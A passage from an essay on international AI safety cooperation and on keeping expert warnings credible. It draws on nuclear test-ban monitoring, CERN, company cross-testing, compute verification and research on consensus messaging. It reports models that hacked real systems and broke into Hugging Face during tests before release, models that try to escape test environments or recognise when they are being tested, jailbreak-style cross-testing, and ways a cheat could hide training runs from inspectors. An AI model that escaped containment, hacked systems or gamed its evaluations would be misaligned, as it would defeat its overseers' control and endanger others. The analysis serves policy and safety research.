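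Eisenhower acted on this the day after the conference closed, announcing on 22 August that American tests would stop at the end of October and inviting the Soviet Union to treaty talks (Time's *A Test-Ban Primer*).

That autumn, new American tests in Nevada produced weaker seismic signals than the experts had assumed. The smallest explosion that the same stations could reliably identify now looked closer to 20 kilotons than to five. The Soviet negotiators had embraced the 180-station plan, and for months they refused to listen to the new evidence, Time reported. An American physicist then calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity might make its signal 300 times weaker. In a small test in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966, the signal was about 70 times weaker.

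Eventually the remaining dispute was over the number of inspections a year. Moscow offered up to three, and Washington wanted at least seven. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, and countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next thirty years.

Richards and Zavales note in their history of seismic monitoring that most people in 1963 thought seismic methods weren't good enough. That view was too pessimistic. By the late 1960s seismologists could do what negotiators had wanted in 1963, partly because the dispute had led Washington to spend a lot of money on seismology. Nobody built the network proposed in 1958, which would have done better still.

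In 1958, experts gave politicians a firm number based on one nuclear explosion. When the number changed, the Soviet side could treat the correction as a trick, and doubts about the number also suited people who opposed a test ban for other reasons. AI scientists could easily make the same mistake. A joint finding is safer if it comes with a date for revising it and a list of the data that would change it.

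### American seismographs in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. Evgeny Velikhov, who had led the Soviet scientists' committee against missile defence, arranged it on the Soviet side. Private donors paid for the American share. By July, American university seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the test site there. The Pugwash scientists had suggested something similar in 1962, and Soviet officials had refused most such requests since.

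At the time, the Soviet Union had stopped testing and the Reagan administration was saying that nobody could verify a test ban. The Americans in Kazakhstan couldn't commit the US government to anything, but they showed that Soviet officials would let foreigners with instruments into a closed military region, which many people in Washington had thought impossible.

The recordings also bore on a long-held suspicion among American officials that the Soviet Union was exceeding the 150-kiloton limit on tests that the two countries had agreed in 1974. The officials estimated the size of Soviet explosions from the strength of distant tremors. The magnitude of a tremor rises by about 0.75 when the explosion is ten times bigger, so an error of 0.4 in magnitude changes the estimated size by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.75), or about 3.4. The hard, cold rock under Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves better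 than the rock under Nevada does, so anyone who used Nevada as a guide would overestimate Soviet tests, perhaps enough to make a legal test look like a violation.

When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during tests. Still, in 1988 each government measured one explosion at the other's test site, this time officially.

### Twenty years of practice

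The UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, to design an international exchange of seismic data. Its mandate allowed members to work out what a network would detect, but excluded the political question of whether this was good enough to police a treaty.

Talks on a full test ban collapsed in 1980 and proper negotiations didn't begin until 1994. The group kept meeting throughout, and ran three big trials:

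- **1984:** 37 countries sent in basic readings from 75 stations, mostly over the telegraph network used for weather reports.
- **1991:** 34 countries exchanged full recordings. Four data centres processed them separately and then had to reconcile their lists of events.
- **From 1995:** a single centre near Washington collected and analysed the data continuously.

By the time negotiators wanted a monitoring system, one was already working. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and the seismic part of that network grew out of the third trial. The treaty still isn't in force because several countries that must ratify it haven't, but the stations are running and detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests.

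The experts could keep going for so long because the work was cheap and useful for studying earthquakes, and because countries conceded nothing by taking part. Countries also didn't have to trust each other's word, because instruments in Sweden can detect a tremor in Kazakhstan. The trials mattered more than the papers because they exposed routine problems, such as incompatible data formats, that could have made a treaty fail in its first year.

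### Who pays for CERN, and why

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for scientists who want to share a laboratory as well as data. Twelve states founded it in 1954 and 25 now belong. They pay roughly in proportion to national income, so Germany covers about a fifth of the annual budget of around 1.3 billion Swiss francs. Each state sends two delegates to the governing council, usually an official and a scientist, but has one vote regardless of how much it pays.

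States joined CERN mainly because none of them could afford a competitive particle accelerator alone, and their best young physicists were leaving for America. Governments also liked the idea of French and German scientists working together so soon after the war. Britain hesitated because it had good accelerators of its own. AI could face the same problem, since the countries and companies that are ahead have the least reason to share.

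CERN's founding convention rules out work for "military requirements" and obliges the laboratory to publish its results. These terms made membership easy to accept, because discovering a new particle would not give any country a decisive military or commercial advantage. Even so, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine, a decision that affected about 500 scientists.

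### A CERN for AI

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for different things. The European Commission used it in 2025 for a €20 billion plan to build large computing centres that European companies and researchers would share. The International Center for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a laboratory for trustworthy AI. A 2023 proposal called MAGIC went furthest. Under it, one international laboratory would build the most advanced AI and everyone else would stop.

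The think tank put the cost of its laboratory at €30–35 billion over the first three years, or about eight times CERN's budget each year. Europe could afford that, but the AI industry spends far more. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, AI investment this year is on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy, which means several hundred billion dollars, or a few hundred times what CERN spends. A joint laboratory trying to match the leading companies could fall behind while it was still being built.

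Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. If the laboratory published its models as CERN publishes its data, anyone could remove the safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. If it kept them secret, the members would have to decide who could see them, and the United States is unlikely to show China its best methods. Commercial value makes this worse. CERN gave away the World Wide Web in 1993, when hardly anyone knew what it was worth, but every government already knows that a leading AI model is worth a lot of money.

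The ITER fusion reactor in France is a precedent for a joint project that includes both the United States and China. Its members signed the agreement in 2006, and research isn't due to start until 2034.

The comparison with CERN works much better for a laboratory that studies safety and doesn't build frontier models. It could publish most of its results, would need far less computing power, and wouldn't threaten anyone's profits. But its scientists would depend on the companies for access to the frontier models they study. MAGIC would avoid that problem, but governments would first have to agree to shut down its competitors, and that treaty would be far harder to negotiate than the one that created CERN.

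### Agreeing what to study

Scientists have at least agreed on a list of research problems. On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore. Eight organisers had drafted a text from existing research agendas, and they revised it over several rounds of comments from the participants. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published the result two weeks later. They left policy out and sorted the technical problems into three areas:

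- **Risk assessment:** measuring how likely and how severe a harm is, and letting outsiders check the measurement without stealing the model.
- **Development:** specifying what an AI system should do, building it that way, and verifying that it does so.
- **Control:** monitoring a system once it is running and intervening when it goes wrong.

The most useful idea in the text is the "area of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors gain from sharing. Tegmark and colleagues compare it to Boeing and Airbus sharing aviation safety information, since a crash hurts both. Their examples for AI include risk thresholds, some kinds of evaluation and some ways of verifying claims.

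The second meeting, on 18–19 May 2026, led to a new edition in July with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention wasn't enough. It also gave more attention to models that anyone can download and to AI systems that can tell when they are being tested. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

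The 2025 list of contributors includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but nobody from a big Chinese technology company. The 2026 list adds people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. People like these are missing from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and they probably found it easier to sign up to a research agenda than to a red line. Contributors took part as individuals, though, and neither list includes anyone from the US government's AI testing centre.

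Agreeing on priorities required little of the contributors, who promised no money or staff. The 2026 edition acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. More research wouldn't have helped where companies weren't using those methods.

### The network of institutes

Government institutes do some of this work together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China isn't a member. In its mission statement (2024), the network planned to share research, run joint tests, develop common ways to interpret results, and help countries with less expertise take part.

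In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably played a part too, since Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names, and a network about measurement is easier for the current American government to stay in. The Group of Scientific Experts survived by sticking to measurement, so the new name may be a reasonable compromise.

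The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice, described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide tells outside evaluators how to choose a test that fits the question, how to keep settings and scoring consistent so that results are comparable, and how to bring out a model's full ability. It is the AI equivalent of agreeing on data formats. If two institutes test the same model with different settings, a gap between their scores may only reflect the settings.

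Members now plan to agree on methods for testing agents, but they work much more slowly than the companies. One guide took them over a year and a half. Their access to models also depends on governments. In October 2026, after a hold by the White House, Britain's AI minister said the country's institute would keep testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Since this hold affected a close ally, a Chinese institute should expect more difficulty getting access.

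China could still take part in narrower joint work. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that American and Chinese officials first discuss how to test models for extreme risks. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests of this kind, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. It would be worth having both sides run the same tests on the same downloadable model, since neither would have to hand it over.

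### Companies testing each other's models

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models stuck well to their original instructions when users tried to override them, but were weaker than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting some attempts to get round their safeguards. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made up more facts.

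In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than its o3 model to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Neither company found a seriously misaligned model.

The scores don't make a fair ranking, because OpenAI staff had written some of the prompts specifically to break OpenAI's models, and these may have been easier for Claude. The exercise was more useful for showing each company tests it hadn't thought of, but it didn't build much trust. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access, claiming OpenAI had broken its terms by using Claude data to compete (iAfrica).

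In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had nearly made a more formal arrangement. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, summarises the terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, through the ordinary software interface. Neither would have kept the other's data.

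Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal reached the contract stage and then fell through for unknown reasons. He suggests two obstacles. A tester who can question a model at length can also use the answers to train a cheap copy. And if a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing, the warning becomes evidence in any lawsuit. Ehsan concludes that such testing can't stay voluntary, because the first company to join takes on a legal risk that the others avoid. His reasoning is plausible, but the 2025 exercise took place without a law requiring it, so "can't" is too strong.

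Leaving out unreleased models was a serious gap. The Anthropic and Meta models that hacked real systems in 2026 did so in tests before release, when a rival's testers wouldn't have seen them. A government institute or an independent evaluator is better placed than a rival to test unreleased models, because it has no product of its own to improve.

Some cooperation has continued. OpenAI was working on safety with both Anthropic and Google DeepMind by mid-September, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three didn't need an exemption from competition law (Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*), which companies often cite as a reason not to coordinate.

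### What a limit on AI would have to check

If governments agreed to cap the computation used to train any one model, each would want to know whether the others were cheating, and AI produces nothing comparable to the seismic waves from an underground nuclear test. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Researchers can't yet look inside an AI model and prove to everyone's satisfaction that it is harmless.

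Computing hardware is easier to check than a model's intentions. An inspector would need answers to at least five questions.

| Question | Possible method | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the advanced chips? | Sales records; chips that answer timed signals | Location software exists, but no treaty uses it |
| Are there secret data centres? | Satellite images, electricity use, whistleblowers | Familiar intelligence methods, better for big sites than scattered ones |
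| What are the declared chips doing? | Power and network monitoring; recomputing parts of a training run | Demonstrations on small models |
| How capable is the finished model? | Agreed tests | Many tests exist, but models increasingly recognise them |
| Can inspectors check without learning secrets? | Sealed devices that report only "yes" or "no" | Mostly designs |

The location method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. If a trusted server sends a chip a signal and gets the reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer unless someone has copied the secret key that identifies the chip.

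Inspectors could check what chips are doing by having them save occasional snapshots of the model in training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat a small part of it to see whether they got the same result. They wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a forbidden run used 5 percent of the declared chips, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of those chips with probability 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. For a given percentage, the sample doesn't have to grow with the total number of chips. But sampling only covers chips that the inspectors know about.

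That makes hidden chips the equivalent of the bomb in the cavity. If the limit were 10^26 operations and each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, reaching the limit would take about 1.16 million chip-days, or 116 days on 10,000 chips. A site that big is hard to hide. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same ability to a third every year, then after three years 1,000 chips could produce that ability in about 43 days, and a cheat could spread them over several ordinary-looking buildings. Regularly lowering the limit would help for a while, but at some point checking hardware might stop working altogether.

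The most thorough study so far, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, reaches a fairly hopeful conclusion. It identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance, which rely on features of the chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. But many of the devices have yet to be built and tested against attempts to defeat them. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for help with tools of this kind, which suggests that the companies don't have them either.

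American and Chinese engineers don't need a treaty to start testing ways to detect hidden training runs. They could rent a modest computing cluster in a third country, perhaps Singapore, and have one team hide a training run while the other tried to find it. They could use an old, published model so that neither side gave away anything valuable. The teams could then swap roles and publish which hiding methods went undetected.

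## Keeping warnings credible when experts disagree

Better measurements may settle some disputes about AI, but anyone who wants to ignore a warning can still find a qualified scientist who rejects it. The organisers of a warning must decide how much of this disagreement to show. Most of the experiments that could guide them are about climate change.

### Telling people that scientists agree

In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues report an experiment with 1,104 Americans. Ten groups saw versions of the message that 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that people are causing climate change, and an eleventh read unrelated news. The message raised people's estimates of the share of climate scientists who agreed by 12.8 percentage points compared with the eleventh group. The researchers called the belief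 that scientists agree a "gateway belief" because they thought it made people more worried about climate change and then more willing to support action.

Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalysed the data and found little evidence for those later steps. Support for action differed between the two groups by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, and belief in climate change by 1.3 points. Chance could easily explain both differences. A replication with 6,301 Americans, *The Gateway Belief Model*, again found a chain from perceived agreement to support for action, but even when such a chain exists, its effect on support can be very small.

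The largest test so far, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), points the same way. Its 10,527 participants had underestimated the consensus by 12 points on average, and the researchers showed the message to some of them. They measured effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, *d* can be converted to the share of the comparison group who scored below the average person who saw the message. A share of 50 percent would mean no effect.

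| What the message might change | *d* | Share of comparison group below the average message reader |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

These were convenience samples in which two-thirds of the people had degrees, so the exact figures may not hold for whole countries. Adding that 88 percent of experts call climate change a crisis didn't increase worry or support further. The message changed estimates of the consensus most among people who distrusted climate scientists, largely because they had started with lower estimates. But the effects may not last. Kahan cites an earlier American study in which a similar message changed beliefs, but the change had faded six months later.

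Dissent seems to have more effect on support for policy. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) varied what 1,000 Americans heard about scientific agreement on an environmental problem. Hearing about even a small sceptical minority reduced support for dealing with the problem. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate, which suggests that they had assumed scientists agreed. If AI is similar, an organiser will gain few supporters by announcing a consensus and could lose more than that if someone visibly dissents.

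### One expert from each side

Journalists often present a scientific dispute by quoting one expert on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested how this affects people who also know how many experts hold each view. He recruited 402 Americans online and analysed the answers of 393. Each person saw one statement about economics and the percentages of a panel of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. On a carbon tax, for example, 93 percent agreed with the statement and 2 percent disagreed, while on the minimum wage the split was 38 to 36. Some people also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

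The two comments made people see less agreement, even though the percentages were on the same screen. This happened almost entirely with the statements on which economists did agree. The comments also made people less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The effects were modest. The comments' effect on how well people told agreement from division accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in perceived agreement that other factors left unexplained, and about 2 percent for judgments about policy. In similar experiments with film reviews, the effect was larger (*d* of 0.59, against 0.29 and 0.35) when people had to rate each comment and so pay attention to it.

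A television debate between a worried AI scientist and an unworried one is therefore fairly harmless on a question that divides the field, such as how likely loss of control is. It would mislead viewers more on whether current models sometimes invent facts, which hardly any AI scientist denies. Telling viewers how many scientists hold each view reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes research in which a statement about the broader consensus reduced the weight readers gave to climate deniers.

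It also helps to say who the dissenter is. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025) reports three small experiments, with 320 people in total, in which participants trusted a scientist more when the person contradicting that scientist had no expertise in the subject. But the best-known dissenters on AI are experts, so the organisers of a warning have to answer their arguments.

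### What researchers have tested on AI

Experiments on disagreement among AI experts are scarce. The nearest ones from 2025 and 2026 test other things:

- **Consensus about benefits:** *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people that scientists agreed indirectly increased support for AI research. The messages were about useful AI, not dangerous AI.
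- **Headlines about extinction:** Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms.
- **Different warnings:** *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test by advocacy groups with 1,063 people, found that extinction was the least effective theme.
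- **A talk with an opponent present:** *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event that included a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50 to 70 percent. They had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so this says little about the public.

In summer 2026 the message-testing firm Engagious ran focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals turned dials to show how they felt about what they heard. In July the groups heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of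 how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the break-in. Many were horrified, and the future dangers no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

This wasn't a randomised experiment, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the difference the incident caused. The finding is still useful for anyone planning to put company heads at the top of a letter. The July groups also supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so people may not need to accept a warning before they support action.

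*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI scientists' work was having unintended consequences. However, political ideology predicted views of AI scientists much less than it predicted views of climate scientists. An organiser who keeps the subject from becoming partisan would protect an advantage that climate scientists have largely lost.

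The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run. One group could read that many AI scientists fear loss of control, a second the same claim with the actual range of estimates, and a third nothing. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as *d* = 0.1 between two groups, researchers need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1², or 1,568 people in each. Three groups would take about 4,700 people, fewer than half as many as Hoes and Gilardi used.

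### Nuclear winter

On 30 October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned in *Parade*, a magazine that came with American Sunday newspapers, that smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war could block sunlight and freeze much of the world. The scientific paper, by Sagan and four colleagues, appeared in *Science* that December and estimated that after a large war, temperatures in the middle of continents could fall to between −15 and −25°C. The simple computer model behind this estimate had no oceans to supply warmth and no winds to move smoke and heat, and the paper acknowledged that oceans would soften the effect.

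Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a model that included oceans and winds. In 1986 they reported much less cooling, about 10 to 15°C on land in summer, and far less if the war happened in winter. They thought the most apocalyptic conclusions were now very unlikely, but warned that the cooling could ruin harvests and starve people far from the fighting.

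Sagan and his colleagues revised their figures in 1990. They now expected northern land to cool by an average of 10 to 20°C in midsummer, and by up to 35°C in some places. The two groups' estimates had moved much closer together because both groups were trying to measure the same thing and accepted better models for measuring it. Scientists still disagree about how much smoke a war would produce, but the evidence for the basic danger has held up through forty years of criticism.

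Sagan damaged the warning's credibility in other ways. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay published at about the same time as the *Science* paper, he used the paper's results to argue for very deep cuts in nuclear weapons, which gave opponents of the cuts a reason to attack the science. In 1991 he predicted that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. The smoke stayed lower than he had feared, and its effects were mostly regional. Sagan later publicly listed this prediction among his mistakes.

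### Tobacco

By 1953 several studies had found that smokers were much more likely to get lung cancer. That December the heads of the big American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm. In January 1954 they published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers. In it they said that scientists disagreed about the cause of lung cancer, and they promised to pay for more research.

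At that stage some doubt was reasonable. The best-known doubter was Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, who suggested that a gene might make people both want to smoke and get cancer. Fisher was also a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered the suggestion with a simple argument. Suppose smoking is harmless, and a gene carried by a share *p* of smokers and *q* of non-smokers multiplies the risk of cancer by *R*. Smokers would then have this many times the risk of non-smokers:

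(1 + (R − 1)p) / (1 + (R − 1)q)

However large *R* is, this can't exceed p/q. Smokers had about nine times the risk, so to explain this, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among them. If 10 percent of non-smokers carried it, at least 90 percent of smokers would have to, and nobody had found anything like that.

The tobacco companies kept publicly disputing the link between smoking and lung cancer into the 1990s. In 1958 British tobacco scientists had visited American colleagues, many of whom worked for the industry, and reported that all but one believed smoking caused lung cancer. A 1969 memo at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson summed up the strategy as "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

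An interest group gains most from inventing a controversy when the facts are clear, because it would lose an honest debate. Aklin and Urpelainen's results suggest that even a little visible dissent lowers support for action, so the group doesn't have to win the argument.

### How to tell them apart

An outsider who can't judge the science can still look at how the doubters behave.

| Question | Schneider and Thompson | Tobacco companies |
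|---|---|---|
| Do they offer their own estimate? | Yes, from a better climate model | No, they called for more research |
| Has their position moved with the evidence? | Yes, as did that of Sagan's group | Hardly, for about forty years |
| Do they argue where opponents can answer? | Yes, in journals | Mainly in advertisements and lobbying |
| Who pays them? | Mostly public research funders | Sales of the product in question |
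| Do they say the same in private? | As far as anyone knows | No |

The last question is the most revealing, but outsiders usually learn the answer only after a leak or a lawsuit, decades too late. Money is easier to trace but weaker evidence. Fisher's fee didn't make his idea wrong, and Cornfield's arithmetic was what showed how implausible it was. In practice, the most useful question for doubters is what result would change their minds. Researchers could look for Fisher's gene, but no amount of research would have satisfied the companies.

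Both kinds of doubt can also appear in the same dispute. While Schneider and Thompson were correcting the nuclear winter estimate, the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank, was helping to defend Reagan's missile defence programme, and people close to the institute attacked nuclear winter as political propaganda. Its founding chairman, the physicist Frederick Seitz, had run a medical research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway tell this story in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Organisers who dismissed every critic of nuclear winter as a friend of the arms industry would have dismissed Schneider too.

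Warning people about deliberate attempts to create doubt can make those attempts less effective. In 2017 Sander van der Linden and others tested such a warning in a study of 2,167 Americans. A message about the scientific consensus on climate change raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points, but a misleading petition against the consensus wiped out nearly all of that gain. When people read a detailed warning about the petition first, about two-thirds of the gain remained. Using the same technique against honest critics would make people more certain than they should be.

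### Are the incidents engineering failures?

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but disagrees with both about how dangerous AI is. He has argued that the 2026 security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than a threat to human existence, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*. On this view, developers gave powerful software access to tools and a badly secured network, and the remedy is to secure the network. He has long held that a machine can be intelligent without wanting power, and that language models will not lead to human-level AI. He favours systems that plan actions within built-in limits, and has founded a company to develop them.

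He is clearly right that better engineering would have prevented the break-ins. But a network's weakness doesn't explain why a model looked for it without being asked. Bengio lists three conditions for loss of control, and fixing the network removes only one of them, surroundings that allow it. LeCun's low opinion of language models is also less reassuring now that agents built on them do research tasks that take people days.

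Companies could help settle this by publishing how often models try to escape a test environment, as well as how often they succeed. Suppose a model tries to escape in 20 of every 1,000 test runs and succeeds in 5. If the company improves its barriers and the model still tries as often but never succeeds, LeCun would be right about what prevents harm today. People who worry about the model's goals would also be right that the problem remains and that a more capable model might find a way through. If attempts became rarer without any change in training, those people would have less to worry about.

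### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products that use them, and changing how organisations work, which is slow. Factories had to be redesigned around electric motors, so they took decades to make good use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be similarly slow, especially in medicine and other fields where mistakes can cause serious harm.

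They also think people can keep control of AI by familiar means, such as limiting what a system can access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. So they would put less effort into making the model safe and more into making society resilient. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few points of failure.

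Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a serious alternative to the case for pacing, and its strongest evidence is how slowly most organisations change. It is weakest inside AI companies, where the people who build the systems are also the first to use them. Anthropic didn't have to wait for hospitals or regulators to change before using Claude to write most of its code. The July break-in also happened during internal tests, before there was a product to adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that staff found and contained the activity with ordinary security measures, as they recommend, but that reply depends on people continuing to notice such activity in time.

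Their work does well on the questions in the table. They made testable predictions, for example that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and other political events. In November 2025 they published an article in the magazine *Asterisk* with members of the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI overtaking people within a few years. Although the two sides disagree about almost everything else, they agreed that AI systems shouldn't control critical infrastructure on their own, that nobody has solved alignment, and that companies should be more open about what they build. These points are a decent start for a joint statement, and they might appeal to many other experts, because the two clusters in Field's survey were divided in much the same way.

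### Do company warnings serve the companies?

Critics say AI companies' warnings are a form of advertising, because they make the companies' products sound powerful enough to end the world. Critics also say the warnings are a means of regulatory capture, in which established companies get rules written to keep out competitors. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said in 2023 that big companies were using fear of extinction to promote rules that would hurt open-source rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering".

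The companies do have such motives, as the timing of Anthropic's June appeal suggested, but these don't explain all the warnings. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in a February 2015 blog post, months before OpenAI existed. Emails released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show its founders worrying privately in 2017 about an "AGI dictatorship". The AI founders were fairly consistent in private and in public on this point, unlike tobacco executives. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and many university scientists who give similar warnings hold no shares in the companies.

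The best test for regulatory capture is who would bear the burden of a proposed rule. An outside audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 25 percent of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. A company that wants the audit to apply to everyone may be trying to get rid of small rivals. A company that supports exempting small developers, and accepts inspections that could delay its own next model, is harder to accuse of this. A warning can be both self-serving and true, so it is best to have independent scientists state the danger and ask companies only for evidence and commitments.

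### What keeps a warning believable

**Statements should give the range of views.** If a statement says "Experts warn of catastrophe", a reporter can look for an expert who disagrees. A statement that gives the spread of estimates, and explains why people at each end think as they do, already includes the sceptic's view. This could reduce support somewhat, as Aklin and Urpelainen's results suggest, but LeCun's and Narayanan's doubts are already well known, so nobody can hide the disagreement.

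**Facts and policy belong in separate documents.** Sagan could have published his temperature estimates and left the essay about cutting arsenals to someone else. Scientists can probably say what they want done without losing much trust, though. In an experiment published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power plants, not when he urged action in general or limits on coal plants. The better reason to use two documents is that readers can accept the facts without the policy, or support the policy while doubting the danger, as people in the Engagious groups did.

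Signers of a warning could list their employer, any shares in AI companies, and major funders beside their names. Disclosure can strengthen a warning. For example, if readers know that an employee has valuable shares, they can see that the employee is arguing against their own financial interest by asking for slower development. Dissenters should disclose their interests too, including a scientist who is building a rival kind of AI.

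**Scientists should make claims that people can check.** In April 2027 anyone can check whether the scientists at the London dialogue were right about hacking by people outside governments. But they predicted only that these hackers would have "some" of the abilities of states, and many outcomes would fit that. It would be better to name a particular ability and give a probability. One wrong prediction at 80 percent wouldn't prove much, but about sixteen out of twenty such predictions should come true. The organisers also need to publish the wrong predictions, as Sagan did.

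### When a warning claims too much agreement

In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, condemning "conspiracy theories" that Covid-19 didn't have a natural origin. Many readers took it to mean that science had ruled out a laboratory accident, although nobody had yet been able to investigate that possibility properly. The signers declared no competing interests. It later emerged that Peter Daszak had drafted the letter, and that his organisation had passed American research money to the virus laboratory in Wuhan. He had said in emails that he didn't want the letter to look as if it came from one organisation.

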